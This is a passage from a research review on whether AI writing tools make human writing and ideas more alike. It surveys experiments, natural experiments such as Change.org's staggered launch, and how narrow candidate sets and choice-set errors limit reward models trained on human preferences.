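Jo and Raghavan measured adoption, meaning how closely people kept to the chatbot's text, by looking for matching runs of ten words in the stories and three words in the much shorter pitches. Most people copied either a lot or very little. The originality reward led people to copy less. In the pitch trial, median adoption was 67% with that reward and 87% with the quality reward.

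Jo and Raghavan then split the assisted writers at the median into low and high adopters. In the story trial, low adopters' stories were significantly more alike than unaided stories in only one of 14 tests, compared with ten of 14 for high adopters. Low adopters sent the chatbot nearly three prompts each on average but wrote most of their stories themselves, so the stories contained little chatbot text to make them similar. In the pitch trial, the pitches of low adopters with the quality reward were still more alike than unaided pitches on five of seven measures, probably because many of these writers had also copied a good deal.

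This comparison doesn't show that copying less would make a person's writing more varied. Jo and Raghavan assigned the chatbot and the rewards at random, but people chose how much to copy. Someone with an unusual plot in mind may reject a draft because it doesn't fit, and would have written an unusual story anyway. Low adopters in the story trial also had less experience writing with AI (1.26 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.84 for high adopters), so the two groups differed before the trial.

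### Varying what the AI offers

A designer can also give people different menus without changing their incentives. Doshi and Hauser had used the same request to generate all the story ideas for each topic. Wan and Kalman (2025) adapted that experiment in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* by having GPT-4o write as ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes. One persona was Carlos, a technology enthusiast from the Caribbean who loves comedy. His plots included one about learning to communicate with aliens through balloon animals.

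Each persona supplied 30 plots about adventures on other planets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average embedding similarity was 87.4 between plots from the same persona and 82.9 between plots from different personas. Wan and Kalman also generated 30 plots by giving GPT-4 the original request from Doshi and Hauser, and the average similarity among those plots was 91.0.

The researchers then analysed stories by 97 people. Depending on their group, people could request no plots, one plot or up to five, with the plots drawn at random from the pool of 300. The table shows how each menu changed a story's similarity to the average story in its group.

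| Ideas available | Same request for everyone (Doshi and Hauser) | Ten personas (Wan and Kalman) |
|---|---|---|
| One | +0.87 | −0.49 |
| Up to five | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Neither decrease was significant. The experiment had only a 55% chance of detecting differences as large as those it found, so it is weak evidence that personas make stories more varied than unaided writing. It is better evidence that personas prevent convergence, because with one idea available, the gap between the two experiments is about 2.6 times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the experiments also used different models and different groups of people, and Wan and Kalman had no group that received the uniform ideas, which they would need to show that the personas made the difference.

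Personas require no extra effort from writers, who click the same button as before. Wan and Kalman analysed the stories' similarity and vocabulary but not what readers thought of their quality, so it is unclear whether the strange plots helped as much as the standard ones. Developers could similarly vary the responses that people compare in alignment training.

Another way to vary the menu is to add a second assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people, who each had about five minutes for an argumentative essay and five for a creative one. One group wrote alone, another received short comments on their drafts from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third received comments from both. The paired assistants had different roles. On the argumentative essay, one raised objections while the other checked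 logic and evidence.

Like Padmakumar and He, the researchers compared the essays' key points, but they used embeddings to measure similarity. The average similarity was 0.735 without an assistant, 0.748 with one and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not (p = 0.065).

The experiment introduced a second model and specialized roles together, so it can't separate their effects. It may also understate the benefit of a pair of assistants. The people with one assistant were split between Claude and GPT-5.2, so many of the comparisons in that group were between essays written with different models. People who all shared one model might have written more similar essays.

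One assistant improved the essays by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and two improved them by 0.23, but the difference was not significant. The main drawback of the second assistant was distraction. People with two were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and one person said that the comments popping up from both made it harder to focus.

### Getting people's own ideas first

People may depend less on an AI's suggestions if they have already come up with ideas of their own. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people to list reasons supporting a health claim, for example that urine does not relieve a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write three reasons of their own first.

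People who started alone gave reasons that overlapped less in wording with GPT-4's suggestions (0.65, compared with 0.90, on the researchers' scale). Some of this difference was inevitable, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. They also listed more reasons, 5.6 on average instead of 3.9, though the difference was not quite significant. The delay did not significantly affect how varied each person's list was. Qin and colleagues did not compare different people's lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether delaying the AI preserves collective diversity. People who started alone took about 24% longer (711 seconds instead of 575) but felt more ownership of the result.

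Jo and Raghavan's story trial suggests that delaying access to a chatbot is not enough to preserve diversity. Everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story before the chatbot became available, but the assisted stories were still more alike than the unaided ones.

How the AI responds to a person's idea also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) had 486 people propose new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or sensors. In three groups, people wrote a first idea before GPT-4.1 responded. For one group, it rewrote the idea. For another, it offered three alternatives and then three ways to develop the idea. For the third, it supplied facts and analogies from other fields and asked questions. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI.

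| What GPT-4.1 did | Change in diversity from first to final idea | Quality compared with no AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | −0.09 | +0.55 |
| Offered suggestions | −0.03 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Asked questions | +0.07 | +0.36 |

The diversity figures measure how far each idea is from the average first idea in its group, so a group whose ideas all moved in the same direction could score well without becoming more varied. But when Maier and colleagues compared the final ideas within each group, those of people who had answered questions were still more varied than the rewritten ones, by 0.76 standard deviations. People who answered questions also had better ideas than people who used an ordinary chatbot, though not more varied ones. The ideas of people who used the ordinary chatbot were no better than those of people without AI.

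In a sample of 20 conversations from each AI group, 90% of the people whose ideas GPT-4.1 rewrote added nothing to the new version. People who were asked questions contributed more. One person, who had proposed using car cameras for video calls, turned the idea into a security system after learning that the cameras could work in low light and infrared. However, people rated their mental effort 0.86 standard deviations higher with questions than with rewriting.

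The rewriting group could use only ten words for their first ideas, so GPT-4.1 had more to fill in. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, gave everyone the same 15-word limit and led to the same conclusions.

Coaching does not always protect diversity, and the AI-written strategies in the 2024 experiment by Kumar and colleagues did not. Maier and colleagues may have found the opposite because their questions responded to each person's idea, while everyone in the Kumar experiment saw the same kind of general advice.

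### One human stage in an AI process

When AI does most of the writing, a designer can choose where a person contributes. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor in a chain saw the prompt and the previous contributor's work. People did everything in some chains, GPT-4 Turbo did everything in others, and people filled one role in the rest. The data cover 427 stories and 333 human contributors.

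Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt. Diversity averaged 0.53 in all-human chains and 0.19 in all-AI chains. The table shows the results when people filled one role.

| Human role | Change from draft to final story | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | Slight rise | 0.21 |
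| Revising | +0.23 | 0.40 |

Human reviewers added almost no diversity because GPT-4 Turbo was responsible for applying their comments and mostly didn't. Human drafts started out about as varied as drafts based on human plans, but lost more of that variety in later AI revisions. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the model's changes were paraphrases, which keep the plot. That may be why the ideas in a human plan survived better. People were more likely than the model to delete parts of a story or change the role those parts played, and when people revised last, no later AI revision could undo their changes.

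On a seven-point creativity scale, independent readers gave the final stories an average of 4.54 when people revised and 5.33 when they reviewed. Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best balance between creativity and diversity, but the evidence that planning preserves creativity is weak. With about 24 chains per arrangement, they found no significant differences in creativity among the four human roles, and stories with human plans were not significantly more creative than all-human stories.

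Planning requires less human work than revision, because a plan needed only 60 words and occurred once per chain, while each revision needed at least 100 words and occurred twice. A small human contribution at the start also helped in the audit by Terwiesch and colleagues, where GPT-4o solved problems that students had identified.

Li and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a low temperature, which may have exaggerated the gap between people and AI. Raising the temperature or assigning personas made the all-AI stories more varied, but still less varied than the all-human ones.

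### Choosing one word at a time

A chatbot can turn one short request into a whole page, so most of the decisions in the text are not the user's. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose an interface that prevents this. After asking for a revision, users write it themselves by typing or by choosing from a few suggested words or short phrases at each step, as on a phone keyboard.

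In one example, a Wikipedia editor is revising an article about a book. The menu offers "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and the editor chooses "presents" to avoid exaggeration. The next suggestions are "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three exaggerate, so the editor stops to reread the article and types "a structured" instead.

Arnold and Kim describe the aim as a low amplification ratio, which is the amount of information in the system's text divided by the amount the user provides. In Castro and colleagues' model, texts become more alike when users tell the AI too little about what they want. An interface where users make a decision at every step could therefore preserve more of their differences.

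No experiment has yet tested this. Arnold and Kim evaluated the interface only informally and did not measure diversity. They acknowledge that it is slower by design and that people can still tap through the suggestions without thinking. The earlier photo-caption experiment is also a reason for doubt, because the captions became more predictable even though people chose or typed every word.

Interfaces that ask for more input can also be tiring. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested two interfaces that showed suggestions while people wrote their prompts. People who received more suggestions tended to write longer prompts (a correlation of 0.55), but also reported more mental demand (0.49) and effort (0.54).

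### Changing the menu or the person choosing

Personas and a second assistant change the menu the AI offers. Rewards for originality, time to think alone, questions and word-by-word choices affect the person choosing. The human roles in Li and colleagues' chains divide the same way. A human plan changes what the AI generates, while a human reviser decides what to keep of an existing text.

The formula for shared menus shows when each approach helps. Suppose again that ten ideas are equally common and everyone sees the same three. A designer could double the menu to six ideas, or persuade half of the users to rely on their own ideas. The table gives the effective number of ideas, assuming that people who use the menu choose each of its ideas equally often.

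| Share of people who pick from the menu | Three ideas on the menu | Six ideas on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 6.0 |

If half of the people use the menu, the two changes help about equally, raising the effective number from 6.3 to 8.6 or 8.7. If everyone uses it and nothing persuades them to stop, only a more varied menu helps. Tools that rewrite a person's idea are close to this case, because nearly everyone in Maier and colleagues' sample accepted the new version unchanged. Changing the menu also requires less of users, while an originality reward works only as long as people expect to receive it.

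## Texts and works produced before and after chatbots spread

Participants in experiments use whatever tool the researcher provides, usually for a few minutes and with little at stake, whereas applicants to American universities choose their own tools and write personal statements that can affect where they study. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared statements from 372,793 applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and others after.

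### More varied words, less varied ideas

The study by Moon and colleagues includes four natural experiments at four US universities. Instead of random assignment, these rely on an event outside the researchers' control, the release of ChatGPT. The researchers measured variety in the words of an essay, the ideas in its sentences, and the themes of whole essays compared with one another. After the release, essays used more varied words, but the ideas within each essay became less varied and different people's essays became more alike.

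A passage with more varied wording can contain fewer ideas, as two invented examples show. "My grandmother's courage inspired me. Her bravery motivated my ambitions" has nine distinct words out of ten but makes the same point twice. "My grandmother sold fish. My grandmother fixed radios" gives two different facts with six distinct words out of eight.

In human writing, varied words and varied ideas tend to go together. Moon and colleagues found that this link is weaker or reversed in text written by language models. This would explain why raters judged the later essays more creative even though their ideas had converged. The richer vocabulary raised the ratings more than the narrower ideas lowered them, even when raters considered many essays together.

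The natural experiments identify AI use only by date, so they combine applicants who used ChatGPT with those who didn't. Their results also reflect anything else that changed in admissions. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but let universities consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. That gave some applicants a new reason to choose similar subjects. According to *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the study, the shifts were especially large among racial and linguistic minority applicants. The ruling could explain part of the convergence in themes, but it doesn't obviously explain the wider vocabulary. Heavier use of chatbots by people writing in a second language could explain both.

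Three controlled experiments provide more direct evidence about cause. Using AI produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas, including among applicants from the natural experiments. The team had found a similar loss of ideas in 2,200 admissions essays. In that study, *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay.

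An applicant's finished essay doesn't show whether ChatGPT suggested its subject, corrected its grammar or wrote all of it. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) estimates AI use in individual admissions essays from their language, without any record of what applicants did. This method can detect text that resembles a model's output, but it would probably miss an applicant who picked a subject from a chatbot's list and wrote about it in their own words.

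### Petitions with and without an AI tool

The petition site Change.org provides a better comparison group. In 2023 it introduced a tool that drafts a complete petition from a short description of a cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada received full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all four countries equally, which should include most ordinary use of ChatGPT.

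The tool made the vocabulary within petitions about 6% more varied and the median petition 49% longer. It also raised the average embedding similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%. Before the tool, the most common verbs in titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

These figures measure the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not a writer used it. Corpus and colleagues used a classifier built to recognize the tool's output, and estimated that the tool had generated over half of the petitions written with access. The convergence among the generated petitions was therefore probably much larger than the average increase. If exactly half came from the tool, and these were no more like the other petitions than unaided petitions are like one another, only a quarter of pairs would consist of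 two AI drafts. Those pairs would need an average similarity of about 0.46 to raise the overall average from 0.24 to about 0.30.

Some of this increase may reflect length and layout, because the petitions covered many different causes both before and after the tool arrived. Corpus and colleagues also added the similarity analysis after preregistering the rest of the study. Still, the comparison with Australia makes it hard to attribute the increase to a general trend in online writing.

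Independent raters found petitions better written and more persuasive when the writers had access to the tool, but these petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures. Polished language also made a good impression in the admissions study.

The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. These writers' petitions became longer when they gained access to the tool, so a change in who used the site can't explain all of the differences. But the analysis covered features such as length and comments, so it doesn't show whether each person's petitions became less varied.

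Change.org's tool produced a complete draft, so the experiment shows the effect of a default text rather than of choosing from a list. All the drafts came from one model with one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than texts people generate with their own prompts. By early 2026, some visitors to the home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI.

### Measures that disagree

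Vocabulary has not widened everywhere. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) reports that the average ratio of distinct words to total words in essays from an online course fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT's release to 0.577 at least a year after it. Unlike the measure used for the petitions, this ratio isn't adjusted for length, so longer essays could explain part of the decline. Words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "foster", became about ten times as common.

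*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary grew more varied, by 18.9% on a measure that adjusts for length, and the variation in sentence length stayed the same. The paper presents these results as evidence against the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity.

But the vocabulary of one paper is a poor measure of how much it resembles others. Four-word phrases shared between papers were about a tenth more common in 2021 to 2025 than in the previous decade, even after the researchers removed typical AI vocabulary. This could be the same pattern as in the admissions essays and petitions, where individual texts had richer vocabulary but overlapped more with each other. However, the period starts before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't be responsible for all of the overlap.

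### Style in stories, news and research abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) combines trends over time with tests in which models rewrote human texts. Its three studies cover more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

The first part tracked 318,490 stories on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts, starting in January 2018. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. A fall in this variance means that different people's texts became more alike in complexity, though their subjects and arguments could still differ as much as before.

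| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards | Did earlier AI use predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Already falling | No clear change | Fell nearly three times as fast | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell | Yes |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Dropped sharply | Fell | No |

Sourati and colleagues ran the texts through Binoculars, a program that detects AI writing. It works best on texts written largely by a model and is less reliable on texts that mix human and AI writing.

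The last column shows whether the share of texts flagged as AI in earlier months helped predict later variance better than past variance alone. This does not prove causation, because some other trend could have affected the flagged share first and the variance later. The Reddit result is also less reliable than it looks, because the test used the previous 20 months of both series and so had to estimate about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data.

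The news articles are even harder to interpret. Their variance dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, before many reporters could have changed how they worked, and AI use did not predict the drop. A change in what Patch published could explain such a sudden drop at least as well as AI use could.

The decline in the abstracts began before ChatGPT. In a separate opinion article, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) note that global communication technologies were already reducing variation in language. ChatGPT may have sped up this change, but anyone who simply compared averages before and after its release would attribute the whole decline to it.

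The second part avoids these problems by holding the original texts fixed. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The two main instructions were to rephrase a text or to correct its syntax and grammar. With these, the variance of complexity fell significantly in ten of twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It fell most, by about 50%, when Llama rephrased the stories, but rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

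These tests show that a model can make style more uniform without changing the subject. Across the study's datasets, 87% of rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. The arguments may still have changed, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model asked to fix an essay's grammar could also change its conclusion. No writer in either set of tests chose among alternatives or restored a favourite phrase.

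Sourati and colleagues then trained classifiers to guess writers' characteristics from their original texts and applied the classifiers to the rewritten texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for guessing age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 for random guessing. The score for political affiliation fell from 0.664 to 0.591, with random guessing at 0.490. The errors on rewritten texts also skewed towards labelling writers as older, male or Democratic.

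Some of the loss may come from applying the classifiers to an unfamiliar style. Training new classifiers on rewritten texts would show how much information about the authors remained. The third study partly checked this by looking at particular words. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting weakened the link between words about friends and valuing loyalty, but the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained. The models therefore removed only some of the differences between writers.

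### AI-assisted art and science

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), Zhou and Lee studied artists who adopted text-to-image tools. They found that the average novelty of the artists' subject matter fell, but the novelty of their most novel works rose. In visual style, both average and peak novelty fell.

A later study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), found that AI-assisted artists produced novel works at a lower average rate but more of them in total. This is possible because the tools increase output. For example, if an artist goes from publishing 100 works a year, 10% of them novel, to 150, 8% of them novel, the number of novel works rises from 10 to 12. Someone browsing at random will see more repetition, even though there are more new ideas to find.

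Artists chose whether to use AI, so those who adopted it may already have been changing their work. The tools also changed, and some came to accept a rough image or a depth map as well as words, which gives the artist more control. Midjourney offers four pictures, which is closer to a menu than a chatbot's single draft, but the published picture doesn't show the three the artist rejected. If published works become more alike, the four pictures may have been similar to begin with, or the artist may have chosen the most conventional of four different ones.

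Research on AI in science raises a different problem, because much of it concerns AI as a research method. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts. Most of the AI-assisted papers predate chatbots and used methods such as image-recognition networks.

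The researchers measured the range of topics by calculating the diameter of the embedding space that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Only 0.75% of all the papers used AI, so this is a difference between two kinds of research and doesn't mean that the range of topics in science as a whole is 4.63% narrower.

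Individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had good reason to continue even if their field became narrower. The story writers whose work improved with the same AI ideas were in a similar position, but the narrowing in science likely has a different cause. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates where data are abundant. Scientists may choose those problems because AI works well on them, without any system suggesting a list of topics.

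*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel, including in how they combine existing ideas. The overall range of papers could still be narrower, because papers, like the poems about the moon, can differ from earlier work and still resemble one another.

### Why before-and-after comparisons can't isolate menus

Diversity could fall after 2022 without anyone changing how they write. Suppose 100 people write about ten topics, with ten people on each. A chatbot then makes writing easier, and 50 newcomers all write about one of those topics. The effective number of topics falls from 10 to 5, although the original writers are doing what they did before. To rule this out, researchers need to follow the same people over time, as Corpus and colleagues did when they studied petition length.

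A before-and-after comparison can also miss convergence. Suppose the complexity of unaided texts has a variance of 1, while assisted texts have a variance of 0.49 but are one standard deviation more complex on average. If a quarter of people use AI, the variance of the whole collection rises to 1.06 because the two groups have different averages. It returns to 1 when about half of them use AI and falls to 0.49 when everyone does. Something similar may have happened in the online course, where the average ratio of distinct words fell but its standard deviation across essays rose from 0.091 to 0.113.

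Even when AI clearly caused a decline in diversity, the finished texts rarely show how. One person may have chosen from ten suggested topics, another may have asked for a complete draft, and a third may have had a model polish the final version. These uses call for different remedies, since a more varied list of topics would help the first person but not the third.

Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and several studies have used the ban as a natural experiment on the tool's effects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined programmers' output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared software developers in Italy with others in France and Portugal on productivity, shared knowledge and skills. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, measured the number of reviews.

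None of these studies measured diversity. A researcher could use old reviews to test whether reviews from Italy became less alike during the ban and more alike after it, compared with those from a country without a ban. The effect would be hard to detect if few reviewers had been using ChatGPT, since light use of a shared tool barely changes collective diversity. The ban was also easy to get around, and rival tools such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available.

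A ban also might not reverse convergence that AI had caused. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a laboratory study of 61 students, some used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days and then worked without it. Their advantage in creativity disappeared as soon as they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike than those of students who had never used it. If habits formed with ChatGPT persist, four weeks without it would change little.

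Because the Italian ban removed the whole chatbot, even a clear change would not show whether menus or complete drafts had caused it. A staggered launch like Change.org's could separate their effects if writers in some countries received a list of suggested angles, those in others received a full draft, and the company recorded what each writer saw and kept.

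## How the candidate set limits what a reward model can learn

Developers who train language models on human preferences record each candidate set and the response the person picked. These records show which candidate people liked best, but some people may have wanted a response that was not in the set.

### From a pick to a trained model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard procedure, which has four steps. A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt, usually by temperature sampling. A rater picks the one they prefer. After collecting many picks, the developer fits a reward model to them. The developer then trains the language model to write higher-scoring responses, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often repeat the cycle with new picks. Some use a language model as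 the rater, a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, but that model also compares only the responses it is given.

To connect scores with picks, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

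The predicted chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when A's is higher by 3. The developer fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable. If raters choose A over B 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

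The last step ideally multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k × reward), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A weaker penalty makes k larger. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model but learns from the same comparisons, so a narrow candidate set limits it in the same way.

### Why more raters can't fill a gap in the menu

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one. Suppose that the reward for a reply is

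reward = a × brevity + b × spiritual tone

where brevity is 1 for a short reply and 0 for a long one, and spiritual tone is 1 for a spiritual reply and 0 for a secular one. The difference between the rewards of replies A and B is then

a × (brevity of A − brevity of B) + b × (tone of A − tone of B)

If every candidate is secular, the second bracket is 0 in every comparison, so b drops out. Suppose 73% of raters pick a short secular reply over a long one. This puts a at about 1, but b could be −5, 0 or 5, because all three values predict the same picks. Using a million raters instead of ten would make the estimate of a much more precise but would still provide no information about b.

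The same thing would happen if every reply were spiritual, or if some candidate sets were entirely spiritual and others entirely secular, because b affects a comparison only when the two replies differ in tone.

If spiritual replies are rare but not absent, most comparisons still provide no information about b. When one reply in fifty is spiritual and the model draws two candidates independently, only 3.9% of pairs contain one reply of each kind. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would have about 390 such pairs. If one reply in a thousand were spiritual, the same dataset would have about 20.

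Some variation is also uninformative. If every spiritual reply is long and every secular one is short, comparing one of each shows only the combined effect of content and length, a − b. Raters who pick the short secular reply may dislike religious language or long replies.

A real reward model is a neural network that can score any text, so it will still score a spiritual reply. But that score will depend on how the network generalizes from other examples, not on anyone's choice between spiritual and secular replies. In the two-part formula, a common fitting rule that favours small weights would set b to 0, as if raters had no preference about tone. Training would then leave spiritual replies as rare as before relative to secular replies of the same length.

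Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that reward fitting can recover a rater's preferences. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the rater's picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing. The last assumption is doubtful in practice, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models' candidate sets often leave out whole kinds of response.

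### When the learner is wrong about the options

If the menu shown to raters has no spiritual reply, b remains unknown, but an inaccurate record of that menu can produce a false estimate of b. Suppose raters see two secular replies, but the log also lists a spiritual reply that a filter removed before display. The data then appear to show that every rater rejected the spiritual reply, so the fitted value of b becomes strongly negative.

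Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They use "choice set" to mean the options a person actually selects from, which can be as narrow as a consideration set. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

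The robot infers rewards using the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to any number of options. The chance of choosing an option is e^reward for that option divided by the sum of e^reward over the whole set. The robot considers many possible reward formulas and gives more weight to those that make the observed choice likely. An error in the assumed set changes the sum, and so changes which formulas seem likely.

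Freedman and colleagues classify errors by how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the person's actual set, and by whether the actual set included the best option. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot could detect that error immediately.

To compare the types of error, Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot crossing four square grids to reach a goal. Each square contained some amount of lava, and the true reward penalized lava and extra steps. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited, randomly chosen set. The robot used this path to infer the penalties and then planned its own route. They ran 24 trials for each type and measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options.

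| Best option | Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Leaves out some options | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Adds some options | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Adds some options | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every type, so many errors did not affect how well the robot did. Regret can also be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes brings the robot closer to the true reward by chance.

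The first two rows cancel exactly because they describe opposite errors. Suppose a person would demonstrate the same path from a small set or a large one. A robot that assumes the small set then earns a reward of 10, and one that assumes the large set earns 8. Wrongly assuming the large set therefore lowers the reward by 2, and wrongly assuming the small set raises it by 2. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero whenever the person would make the same choice from either set and each error is as likely as its reverse. This result does not apply to a system that always makes the same error.

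The last type is the most harmful because it can reverse the robot's conclusion. In one example, the person can choose between only two paths, both bad, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's assumed set is shorter and has less lava, so the robot infers that the person wants long paths and plenty of lava. A few such cases account for much of the high average regret, and one trial had a regret of 24.7.

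If the robot's set includes every option the person really had, it normally includes a worse one that the person rejected, and that option prevents a complete reversal. The peanut shopper is an exception because they noticed only one pack and so rejected nothing.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because this makes the most harmful type less likely. Their test of a realistic bias shows the risk of this advice. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a better path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the better path, and its regret was 0.666.

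This problem should be rarer in paired comparisons, where the developer normally knows both options, than in logs of everyday use. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) mentions tools that suggest messages to staff helping customers. The staff member sends a suggestion or writes something else, and the choice can help train the next version. If the log counts a suggestion that was below the edge of the screen as rejected, the system makes the same mistake as the robot in the supermarket.

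### When similar candidates split the vote

Even with an accurate record, a reward model can learn the wrong preferences if several candidates are nearly the same. The extended Bradley-Terry formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on the menu.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the picks. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers, leaving "dog" at 50% and "cat" and "feline" at 25% each. The formula instead predicts a third for each, which would mean that adding a synonym for "cat" made some people stop preferring dogs.

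This false assumption can make a reward model score the less popular kind of response higher. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind and 40% prefer another, and the candidate set contains two near-copies of the popular kind and one response of the other kind. Each near-copy gets 30% of the picks and the other response gets 40%, so the reward model scores the less popular response higher by ln(40/30), or 0.29. With one response of each kind, it would have scored the popular one higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

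Models often repeat themselves, so their most common kind of response is likely to appear several times in a set. In Xu and colleagues' simplified model, the common kind loses if the share of people who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the candidates in mixed sets. For example, if the language model writes the common kind 80% of the time, that kind needs the support of more than 50% of raters to win when sets have two candidates, and more than 66% when they have four.

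Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. When each candidate set had one answer from each model, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of picks in new pairs. When each set had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50% and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. If the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the picks evenly, each gets about 23%, which is less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

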